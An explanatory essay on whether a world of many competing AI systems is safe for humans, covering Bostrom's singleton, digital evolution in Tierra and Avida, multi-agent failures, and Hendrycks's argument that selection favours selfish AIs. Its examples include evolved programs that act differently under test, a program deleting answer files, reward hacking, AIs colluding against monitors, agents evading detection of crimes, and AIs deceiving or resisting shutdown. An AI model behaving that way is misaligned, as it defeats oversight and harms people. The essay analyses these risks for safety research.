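# Would a world of many competing AI systems be safe for humans?

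## The question and the terms it needs

In writing on AI, a multipolar world is one in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The systems would compete for computing power, energy, money and influence. Researchers disagree about whether humans would be safe in such a world, and some think the answer is too obvious to discuss.

An exchange on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI safety takes place, illustrates the difference between them. Linda Linsefors commented on *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of work by the philosopher Forrest Landry, who holds that machines and living things need incompatible conditions. She wrote that most of the post seemed to discuss "an ecosystem of competing silicon based life forms", and that she didn't think anyone believed such a setup would be safe for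 humans. She thought the interesting disagreement was about whether people can build an aligned AI, meaning one that cares about humans and their needs.

Linsefors made the same argument in another thread, under *Projects I would like to see possibly at AI Safety Camp*, saying that several agents cannot escape natural selection because they will compete with each other. Another participant replied that this would be a very important finding if true, since many people say we need lots of competing AIs. Linsefors answered that her conclusion seemed fairly obvious, that she did not know what the crux of the disagreement was, and that she would debate it in public if somebody found her an opponent. Opponents should be easy to find, because many proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on having AIs check one another.

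### One power at the top, or several

The alternative to a multipolar world is a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) specifies that this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code might qualify, if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else had reason to join. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

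So whether a world is a singleton or multipolar depends on whether some authority above the AIs can enforce a rule on all of them, not on how many there are. A singleton could contain billions of AI systems with clashing goals, just as a liberal state contains citizens who disagree. Two AIs would be enough for a multipolar world if neither could overrule the other.

People have feared both a singleton and a world without one. Without a singleton, Bostrom expects trouble from problems that no party can solve alone: arms races, a scramble to colonise space that burns up the resources everyone wants, and evolution in directions nobody would choose. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) discusses the last of these at length. Suppose that some of what we value, such as play, friendship or even consciousness, turns out to be a handicap in competition. One country could tax the agents that have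 given these things up and subsidise those that have kept them. But it would then produce less than rivals without such a policy and would eventually fall behind or drop the policy, so only a power with no rivals could sustain it.

Bostrom does not claim that evolution will take this course, only that we have no strong reason to assume it won't. He also concedes that in an open struggle for resources the less efficient kind of agent would not necessarily die out. Plants cannot form alliances; advanced agents can, and they might find ways to make an alliance permanent. (A victorious permanent alliance would, on his definition, be a kind of singleton, so this is less of a concession to the multipolar side than it looks.)

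The fear about singletons is simpler, because if the one power is bad, everything is bad. When a state ruins its economy today, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign inventions filter in, and the example of better-run neighbours encourages reform or revolution. None of that would work against a bad singleton, and with good enough surveillance a singleton might last forever. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. The choice is awkward because rivalry limits the damage a bad ruler can do, but it also harms anyone who gives up an advantage for the sake of something better.

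### Three meanings of "safe"

"Safe" can mean that humans stay alive (survival), that they live well (welfare), or that they can still steer what happens (influence). Writers often misunderstand one another because they mean different things by the word, so it helps to see how humans could lose any one of the three and keep the other two.

Influence is the easiest to lose on its own. People could live long, comfortable lives on the income from an economy run by machines, while their votes and purchases no longer change anything that matters. People can also lose welfare while remaining alive and formally in charge. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes a scenario called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which competition rewards only ceaseless, repetitive labour. Human owners and officials might still make every decision, but each might find that taking a holiday meant losing to someone who took none.

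Survival is harder to isolate, because extinction would end the other two as well. The example has to be one where only some people die. Suppose a war between states armed with AI kills a billion people, and the survivors rebuild, govern themselves and live well. It would be odd to call that outcome safe merely because the survivors were doing fine.

Bostrom draws a related distinction between two ways of being "outcompeted". He is concerned with agents he calls eudaemonic, which are conscious and do some things for their own sake. These agents might run out of resources and die, or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers as before, but with a steadily shrinking share of the world's population and wealth. He considers even the second outcome a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about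 the people now living could reasonably disagree, since a small share of a very large economy can still be a lot. Bostrom himself allows that property-owning robots without feelings might do more good than harm if they enlarged the total enough. But he doubts that the holders of a small share could keep it in the long run, so a loss of influence may later lead to a loss of the other two.

### Natural selection outside biology

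Linsefors's argument rests on natural selection, a word people normally use of animals and plants. The usual statement of what it requires comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin; Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary, though he goes on to offer two new formulations. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

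- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential reproduction.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations; in other words, fitness is heritable.

While these conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed that he was assuming little else. The conditions don't require genes, since any form of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

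They do not require living things either. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, and one mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. If the two start out equal in number, after $t$ minutes the mutant outnumbers the ordinary molecule by a factor of $2^{t/2.0 - t/4.1}$, or roughly 1,450 after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment, and does not imply that the variant is valuable to anyone.

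Software easily fits the same scheme. AI models vary because developers retrain them or give them new tools, and users set them up with different instructions. A copy behaves like its original, and a modified version usually keeps most of the original's behavior. Operators then run more copies of the versions that earn money or please customers and drop the others, which can happen even if no AI wants to spread.

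Software is copied so exactly that copying alone produces almost nothing new, and Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make accidental mutation negligible. He expects new variants to come instead from combining modules, from upgrades, and from what a system learns once it is running. The heredity condition also excludes more than it seems to. If a model became popular because its rival was offline that week, its successors inherit no advantage from that.

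Lewontin's conditions also don't determine *which* traits will spread. Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will favour selfish AIs, which spread themselves at others' expense, but this claim doesn't follow from those conditions and needs its own evidence.

A singleton would not necessarily end selection either. Lewontin argued that selection can act at several levels at once, sometimes in opposite directions. In one fungus he discusses, a mutant particle inside the cell out-reproduces the normal kind, yet a fungus that carries only the mutant dies. Commenters in the AI Safety Camp thread compared selection within a single AI to cancer. Linsefors worried that a lone AI would need perfect defences against parts of itself that had begun to multiply for their own sake. She thought several AIs would face selection however good their internal defences were.

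### How groups of AIs fail

Evolution is one source of trouble, but it is slow, and other things can go wrong within an afternoon. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AIs by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that want the same thing. In a demonstration by Hammond and colleagues, one language model was trained to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The problem should shrink as AIs get better at communicating, except when they have no time to communicate.

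*Conflict* is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for some party without being worse for another, including war and overfishing. They cite the GovSim test, in which Piatti and colleagues had language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Aligning each AI with its owner does not remove this danger, because the owners may want incompatible things.

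*Collusion* is cooperation that we do not want. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, and studies of the effects found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The developers need not have intended this, because a program can learn without instruction that a price war is unprofitable. Collusion may be the most important of the three for the safety question, because a plan that relies on one AI to report another's misconduct fails if the two collude.

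Conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AIs become more capable. When Hammond and colleagues discuss shared resources, they use a group's "welfare" to mean how far the agents achieve their objectives, not human wellbeing. A group of AIs could manage a lake perfectly by this measure and still leave no fish for anyone else.

Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare. That has changed quickly. In a Singapore consensus document on safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a sharp rise in the deployment of agents during 2025 that continued into 2026. They still class managing multi-agent risks among the less mature areas of that research.

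### What the AIs would compete for

The first resource AI systems would compete for is computing power, because it determines how many copies of a system can run and how fast. Computing needs electricity, and money buys both. Influence over laws, customers and officials helps to secure all of these. For the longer run, Bostrom adds space, sunlight and matter. Humans need several of the same things, so the competition could price them out even if no AI bears them ill will. Hammond and colleagues warn that companies may soon deploy agents that use or manage roads, web services and natural resources, and that without some way of governing those agents, the resources could run out or come under the control of a few powerful actors.

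Companies already compete for all of this through their AI products, but at present the company keeps the revenue, and people in it decide which models to run and which to retire. A chatbot has no money of its own, so when it loses customers, the company's shareholders lose money. Competition among the AIs themselves begins when a system's success pays for more copies of it without a person deciding that it should, or when that person's approval has become a formality. This could happen gradually, as firms hand over purchasing, then hiring, then strategy to AI systems.

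Companies today rely on people as workers and customers, so even a ruthless company has to pay some people and please others. An AI business that traded only with other AI businesses might not have to do either.

Opinions range from Landry's view that no such world could remain safe for living things to the view that rivalry among AIs, under suitable laws or market rules, is the best protection humans could have. Bostrom argues that competition needs a single authority above it if evolution is heading somewhere bad. *The Selfish Machine* emphasizes who controls reproduction. AIs that humans breed selectively, as they bred dogs, may well be docile, while AIs that reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger.

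## Tierra and Avida: ecosystems of competing programs

Computer viruses and worms were copying themselves before 1990, but they did not evolve. Programs that copy themselves and evolve without supervision have existed since about 1990, though only inside sealed simulations. Most were tiny, often under a hundred instructions, and nobody had trained them to do anything. But they competed for computing resources, and the winners left more copies of themselves. We can therefore use them to study which traits spread when software meets Lewontin's conditions.

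### How Tierra worked

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) describes Tierra, a computer simulated in software. Programs written in its machine language share a memory, called the soup, with room for 60,000 instructions. To reproduce, a program needs processor time to run its instructions and free memory to hold the copy. Ray treated processor time as the equivalent of energy and memory as the equivalent of space.

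Only the program occupying a block of memory could write to it. Ray added this protection because programs in some earlier simulations had wrecked one another on contact. However, any program could read and run its neighbours' code.

A routine called the slicer let each program run briefly in turn. The number of instructions in a turn was proportional to $L^p$, where $L$ is the program's length and $p$ is a number Ray chose. Since copying a program takes time roughly proportional to its length, a program needs about $L^{1-p}$ turns to reproduce. When $p = 1$, length makes no difference; a smaller $p$ favours short programs and a larger $p$ favours long ones.

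Once programs filled about 80% of the memory, a second routine, the reaper, began to remove them. Every program joined the bottom of a queue at birth, and the reaper removed the one at the top. Programs moved up when their instructions produced errors, and could move down when they successfully ran certain difficult instructions. Badly broken programs therefore died young, and the rest became more likely to die as they aged.

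The system deliberately introduced errors to create variation. It flipped a random bit in memory about once per 10,000 instructions executed, and another about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally executed incorrectly, so one meant to add 1 might add 2 or nothing.

Ray started the soup with a single program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", which could only copy itself. It located the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved that much memory, copied itself across one instruction at a time, and released the copy as an independent program. It executed 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. After about 400,000 instructions, the soup held about 375 programs and the reaper became active. This took two minutes on Ray's laptop, which ran 12 million instructions an hour.

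### What evolved in Tierra

A single flipped bit could turn the ancestor into a parasite. The ancestor's copying routine began with the marker 1100, and the program ended with the marker 1110. If a mutation changed the first marker to 1110, the program identified the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculated its length as 45 instructions, and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring could still reproduce by running the copying routine of any ancestor within reach, usually 200 to 400 instructions away, and they reproduced faster than their hosts because they had only about half as much code to copy. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour on the laptop.

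The parasites harmed their hosts only by crowding them out. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could no longer find a copying routine, so they made errors and the reaper removed them. The hosts then recovered. The two populations rose and fell like those of predators and prey.

Resistant hosts of 79 instructions then evolved and dominated the soup for long periods, while parasites kept reappearing and failing to invade. One parasite of 51 instructions overcame the resistance, though 14 others of the same length did not. Elsewhere, an 80-instruction program that differed from the ancestor in 19 places exploited parasites. When a parasite ran this program's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded its own program's location and length into the parasite's processor. From then on, the parasite's processor copied the program that the parasite had been exploiting. Ray called these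 programs hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites to extinction.

That left a population of close relatives, and cooperation evolved among them. Programs of 61 instructions could reproduce only beside others of their kind, because each used its neighbour's code to pass control back to its own beginning. Sharing code this way let them be 24% shorter than the ancestor. Cheaters of 27 instructions later invaded by sitting between two cooperators and capturing control as it passed between them.

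Some of the improvement was in efficiency. Ray's later paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports that programs improved their copying by a factor of 5.75 in a few hours. But much of the evolution consisted of finding ways to exploit other programs, and nobody had written these exploits into the system. This seems to me the result most relevant to a multipolar world, because once other programs are part of the environment, a program can use their weaknesses as it would any other resource.

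The rule for allocating processor time also strongly affected how the programs evolved. Ray studied the parasites in detail only in soups that favoured short programs. When he made the rule neutral, program lengths stayed near 80 instructions until the soup had executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another million or two instructions of running time. When he favoured long programs, one run produced some longer than 23,000 instructions. Whoever allocates computing power may therefore be able to shape a population of programs without choosing individual programs, although Ray's rule did not let him predict the parasites.

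Parasites could also help keep the community diverse. Ray started one soup with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest lengths survived. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million. Exploitation can stop the best competitor from taking everything, although the hyper-parasites did take over. Advocates of rivalry among AIs want roughly this kind of check, but it does little for whoever is being exploited.

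### Avida and the gamed test

Charles Ofria and colleagues began Avida in 1993, inspired by Tierra. Its programs have private memory and get extra processor time for performing calculations, so selection can favor abilities other than copying. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, and one of the best known took place in Avida.

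Ofria wanted to study how organisms, as researchers call such programs, cope with high mutation rates. Faster replication would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent it. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. The system deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population.

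Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually traced the rise to the test environment, which always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly once they were back in the population.

This behavior requires no cunning. The test deleted mutants that were fast everywhere and kept those that were fast only outside it. Any mutation that made an organism stop when it met the test's inputs would therefore protect later improvements in speed from deletion. Ofria had meant to remove selection for speed, but he had added selection for behaving differently under test.

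He first tried giving the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms began to sometimes skip the calculations that sped them up. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow when tested, and if it passed, it could replicate quickly afterwards. He then solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

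This is only anecdotal evidence. Lehman and colleagues do not say how many runs went this way or how long the adaptation took, and they picked their stories from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising. The story shows that selection can defeat a test, but not how often it will.

This can also happen without an open ecosystem. In another of their stories, researchers were evolving repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and its rivals all received perfect scores. People chose the scoring rule, much as breeders choose which animals to mate, so human control over reproduction does not protect people if they measure the wrong thing.

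The same problem applies fairly directly to AI testing. If developers keep only the models that pass an evaluation, they favour good behaviour, but also any trait that produces good behaviour only during the evaluation. Monitoring models while they are in use, as Ofria ended up doing with his organisms, looks like the better approach. But nobody has as much power over AI systems run by rival companies or states as Ofria had over Avida. He was a singleton there in Bostrom's sense, able to pause the world and inspect or delete any organism, and he still needed three attempts.

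### Replicators from random code

Ray and Ofria both started with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a program was necessary. They started with a soup of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language where only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and split it again. Since instructions and data occupied the same string, a program could overwrite itself or its partner. No rule rewarded copying or any other behavior.

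In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Replicators present by chance at the start could not explain this, because only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 epochs. When the researchers planted one replicator, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Switching off random mutation made little difference, and the researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

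A follow-up involving some of the same researchers has undermined that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that spots a replicator when it first appears, without waiting for it to spread. Finding one took about 5 million tested programs in the original system, 29 million with purely random strings, and only 94,000 with random strings that had a better mix of bytes. People who knew what a replicator looks like chose that mix, so the comparison favors randomness a little. Even so, interaction between programs no longer looks like an especially powerful way to find replicators. Interaction does let them spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the copying steps that build longer strings out of shorter ones, replicators still appeared but did not take over. For anyone who wants to contain self-copying software, limiting its spread may be more realistic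 than preventing it from ever arising.

Replicators also don't arise in every system. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found them with the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, where better copiers replaced the early types. But in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none appeared after billions of executions, even though a handwritten replicator spread easily once inserted. The shortest one they could write was 60 bytes long, perhaps too long to arise by chance.

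Two newer experiments reward replicators for performing tasks. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), random Z80 programs got more chances to interact if they evaluated a polynomial correctly, and the abilities to copy and to calculate evolved together. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes replicators that settled on strategies that did not destroy their partners, even when they had to get energy through joint tasks. Whether competition among programs produces parasitism therefore depends on what the environment rewards and what the programs can do to each other.

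### Language models and Core War

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is more openly hostile. Players write short programs called warriors, which run in the same circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and try to make each other crash. Ray considered such programs unlikely ever to evolve, because their machine code is so brittle that almost any random change breaks it. Others did later evolve warriors by random change, though mostly for small memories. A language model can get around much of this brittleness because its changes are more likely to make sense than random ones.

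Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to write warriors and modify them. The system ran battles and kept the fittest warrior of each behavioural type, so that the search did not settle too early on one approach. In a battle among $N$ warriors lasting $T$ steps, warrior $i$ had a fitness of

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_\tau^i}{\sum_j A_\tau^j}$$

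where $A_\tau^i$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it is not. Survivors split a fixed reward at every step. In a duel, a warrior that destroys its opponent doubles its income for the rest of the battle, so the formula pays for killing as well as for staying alive.

In the first experiment, the opponents did not change. Warriors that the model wrote on its first attempt beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-designed warriors. The researchers then used 1,000 iterations to evolve a specialist against each of the 294. Collectively, the specialists beat 89.1% of the human designs and beat or tied 96.3%. But a typical specialist beat or tied only 27.9%, so most were fitted to one opponent's weakness and had little general skill.

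In the second experiment, each new warrior had to do well against the champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran it 96 times with different starting warriors. Over the rounds, warriors did better against 317 human designs that they had not met during evolution. Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they fared against those opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak, and the researchers could see it only when they pooled many runs. If it holds more widely, competition might push different developers towards similar behaviour, which slightly weakens the case that having many competing AIs guarantees variety.

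This is more an arms race than an ecosystem. The researchers' algorithm chose which warriors to keep, so their survival did not depend on reproducing themselves, and past champions stayed unchanged while new ones trained against them. Kumar and colleagues suggest, as a next step, letting many warriors adapt at once. They also expect real-world language-model systems to begin showing similar dynamics as more of them interact.

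### From evolved programs to trained AI systems

Developers train commercial AI systems to be helpful or honest, and competition could erode those traits, or preserve them if customers will pay for them. We can't learn which from Tierra, because its programs had no purpose that anyone wanted to preserve. Ray did see the general problem. He quotes the theorist Cariani's remark that devices which evolve their own criteria of success would be of little use to us, because their criteria might diverge from ours.

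Evolved programs also had no foresight. The parasite could not look for a better victim, and the hosts could not agree on a defence. An AI system that plans could find a weakness much faster than mutation does, but it could also see that a fight would be ruinous and negotiate instead. Foresight might therefore make competition among AIs either nastier or more peaceful than anything in Tierra, so the simulations should not be read as a forecast.

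Humans were not part of the competition. Ray ran his programs on a simulated computer partly because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. The programs therefore could not take anything people needed, and they provide no direct evidence about human survival, welfare or influence. The simulated computer also supplied their means of reproduction. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts programs of this kind with older theoretical designs in which the replicator contains its own construction machinery. An AI system would likewise depend on chips and power stations that it could not copy along with its code, at least until machines ran the factories too.

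Large AI models are much harder to copy with variation than an 80-instruction program. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that small language models can reproduce with heritable variation. However, the one ready-made model in the tests, among the smallest available, could not pass on its full competence within the researchers' budget. The paper considers competition between lineages of language models for computing power and energy to be still far off. It also notes that a language model, unlike any organism, can set its own mutation rate to zero. Large, capable models might instead modify themselves deliberately and pass on the improvements, without relying on chance mutations like the one-bit flip that produced the first parasite in Tierra.

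## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours selfish AIs

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that commercial AI will come under the same kind of selection as the programs in Tierra, with far worse results for people. He directs the Center for AI Safety and wrote the paper for a general audience. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between states weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which AIs spread.
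2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It produces altruism only in limited circumstances, and AI development does not provide them.
3. The most influential AIs of the future will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks is confident that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions, so he sees the strength of selection as the open question. He expects it to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if companies or countries compete hard. Someone could accept that selection acts on AIs and still think it too weak to matter.

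Hendrycks mainly fears that humans will lose influence and become a "second-class species". He compares their position to that of gorillas. Most people wish gorillas no harm, but what gorillas need conflicts with what people want. The comparison suggests that human survival is at stake too, since gorillas are at risk of extinction.

Hendrycks thinks having many AIs removes one danger. Older accounts of AI risk described a single machine that turned the world into paperclips because someone had given it a silly goal. He thinks such a machine would do badly among rivals with different goals. But competition also means that one well-made AI is not enough, because other developers can build less altruistic AIs that outcompete it.

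### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others. "Information" here means whatever later systems take from it, such as its code or a design that competitors imitate. The AI doesn't have to intend this. A lion that kills another male's cubs can mate sooner with their mother, and so leave more cubs of its own, without intending to. For simplicity, Hendrycks also calls an AI selfish if it helps other AIs but not humans, because similar AIs carry much of the same information.

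In his appendix, Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. One example is an AI that pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals. Another is an AI so charming that people object to switching it off. A third is an AI that automates a task and puts people out of work, even if it has no concept of a human, so the term would also apply to the power loom.

Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness makes his conclusion easier to prove but less alarming. If popular AIs displace workers, then selfish AIs are spreading by this definition, but that doesn't mean they will lie to us or resist being shut down. The argument also depends on deception and power-seeking increasing an AI's fitness, and Hendrycks concedes that grabbing power can sometimes lower it.

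### The agent told not to get caught

Hendrycks's best example of how bad behaviour could be an advantage concerns two companies that give their AI agents similar goals but different limits. A careful company tells its agent "don't break the law", while a less responsible one tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The evasive agent can do everything the careful agent can, and it can also commit crimes that won't be detected. It may seldom do so, but it does better whenever such a crime is useful. Its owner gains on competitors, other companies copy the design, and evasive agents become more common.

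The evasive agent's advantage depends on how often offences are detected. Suppose, using invented figures, that both agents earn £100 a year lawfully and each has ten opportunities to make £5 by breaking the law. If the chance of detection is 2% and the fine is £100, each offence costs £2 on average and leaves a profit of £3, so the evasive agent averages £130 a year. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine rises to £10, which is more than the offence earns. An evasive agent that calculates correctly will then obey the law and lose its advantage, even though nobody has inspected its instructions.

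Extra options can also be a handicap if other people know about them. A supplier may refuse credit to a company whose agent cheats whenever it can, and the careful agent might then win more business. But if suppliers can't tell the two agents apart, the agent that cheats gets both their trust and the proceeds of cheating.

### How the trait would spread

Hendrycks thinks AIs easily satisfy the three conditions. AIs will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them, and because a varied group of models usually makes better predictions than a single one. He calls Lewontin's heredity condition "retention" and interprets it loosely. A model trained from scratch still retains something of earlier models if developers reuse those models' data or architecture.

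Fitness will differ because people copy some AIs more than others. Being useful helps an AI to spread, but so does merely appearing useful or being hard to remove. A company is more likely to keep an AI that is tightly integrated into its daily operations than one that is easy to switch off, even if both are equally good at the job.

The appendix states the conditions more precisely, following Godfrey-Smith. It adds that the trait must be part of the reason why its bearers leave more information behind, and that later individuals must retain it "without developmental bias". Hendrycks justifies the conditions by the Price equation, which he does not write out. One form of it is

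$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for an agent with the trait and 0 for an agent without it, $w$ is the number of copies the agent leaves, and a bar means an average. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures changes during copying, where $\Delta z$ is the average difference between an agent's copies and the agent.

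Suppose a population has ten agents, five evasive and five careful. Each evasive agent leaves three copies and each careful agent leaves two, and then the originals retire. The next generation has 25 agents, of which 15 are evasive, so the evasive share rises from 50% to 60%. The Price equation gives the same increase, since the covariance between evasiveness and fitness (0.25) divided by average fitness (2.5) is 0.1.

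Suppose developers then retrain the copies, and a third of the evasive ones lose the trait. Only 10 of the 25 copies, or 40%, are now evasive, so the trait has become rarer even though selection favours it. The phrase "without developmental bias" excludes this case, but safety training is meant to bias the copies in this way. A developer who can detect the trait therefore has a way to stop it from spreading.

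Short generations matter because these changes compound. If each evasive agent leaves three copies for every two left by a careful agent, the ratio of evasive to careful agents grows by half in each generation. Evasive agents that start as 1% of the population become the majority after 12 generations. That takes 300 years if a generation lasts 25 years, roughly as in humans, and 12 weeks if it lasts a week. Hendrycks imagines AIs that eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

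The argument probably overstates how fast selection would act. Selection can't favour a trait until the trait has affected how many copies an agent leaves. If a fraud takes a year to pay off, rewriting an agent a thousand times an hour produces plenty of variation but no selection for fraud during that year. Short generations matter most for traits with quick results, such as holding on to computing time.

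### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Altruism is common in nature. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and sterile ants work for their colony. Hendrycks considers the mechanisms that could explain such behaviour and doubts that any of them would protect us.

*Direct reciprocity* means helping those who will return the favour. It gives AIs a reason to help humans while humans have something to offer, but Hendrycks expects that to end when AIs become far more capable than any human. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return.

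*Indirect reciprocity* works through reputation. Hendrycks discusses it together with direct reciprocity and gives no separate reason for dismissing it. Other AIs might refuse to deal with an AI known for cheating humans. But banks still lend to farmers who send cattle to slaughter, and AIs might be equally unconcerned about how other AIs treat humans.

*Kin selection* favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if $rb>c$, where $r$ is relatedness, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and $c$ is the number the helper gives up. For example, a gene for giving up one of your own young to help a full sibling ($r=0.5$) raise three more would spread, since $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ is more than 1. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but he is right that kin selection would not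 favour AIs helping us. Our relatedness to an AI is about zero, so no benefit to us would be large enough. Exact copies of the same model have a relatedness of 1, so kin selection would favour their helping one another, perhaps against us.

*Group selection* occurs when groups of cooperators outcompete groups of cheats. It would protect humans only if mixed groups of humans and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks expects AI-only groups to do better once AIs surpass humans at everything, because adding humans would then not improve a group's performance. Group selection also tends to make animals vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzees are towards other troops.

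*Morality and reason* might make AIs kinder as they become wiser, just as people have gradually extended their concern beyond their own tribe. Hendrycks replies that this requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs will act on them. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 51%. The second is less certain than it sounds, because a utilitarian AI might replace us with beings that get more pleasure from the same space and energy, and a Kantian one might refrain from killing us without caring whether we flourish.

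These are good reasons not to expect AIs to be kind by default, but people may still be able to select for kindness. The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He pointed out that people recommend and reproduce the AIs that please them, and most of us don't want ruthless assistants. He also thought owners could give AIs incentive contracts, as employers do with staff, and asked why Hendrycks had not modelled any of this formally.

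*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model of roughly the kind he wanted. It assumes that an aligned AI gives up some of its own reproduction to serve humans, while a self-directed AI does not. Making humanity richer is not enough for selection to favour aligned AIs, because self-directed AIs share the benefit. But AIs of the same lineage also share weights and hardware, so they can all fail together. If people then restore the AIs that have served them and leave the others broken, alignment works like insurance and selection can favour it. How accurately people identify the helpful AIs plays a role similar to that of relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

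When restoration is the only help that people give, this protection has two limits. Below a certain accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all, even among AIs that can't recover without us. And if AIs become good enough at restoring themselves, even perfect accuracy doesn't help. The model doesn't predict when either limit would be reached, but it supports Cowen while AIs need people and Hendrycks after that.

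### His remedies and the AI Leviathan

Hendrycks doesn't believe that any single safeguard will hold, so he wants several imperfect ones layered on top of each other.

Hendrycks begins with the goals that developers reward during training, in which AIs often find loopholes. One AI that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle through the same three targets for points, and never finished the course. Hendrycks also worries about AIs that pursue a single moral theory too far. He suggests a simulated "moral parliament" in which each theory gets delegates according to how likely people think it is to be true. Utilitarian delegates might agree to leave humans alive if Kantian delegates agreed to maximise human wellbeing. The parliament would help with an AI that sincerely pursues the wrong goal, but not with one that deceives its developers about what its goal is.

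For the pretenders he proposes internal safety measures. Researchers could examine an AI's workings for signs of deception, or build in an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the agent takes them. He warns that even a perfect lie detector would miss an AI that had deceived itself. (He mentions that 94% of academics, when asked, placed themselves in the top half of their field.)

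Hendrycks also wants AI to be regulated like aviation, and wants enough cooperation between countries and companies to remove the pressure to compete. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit our ability to decide which AIs persist.

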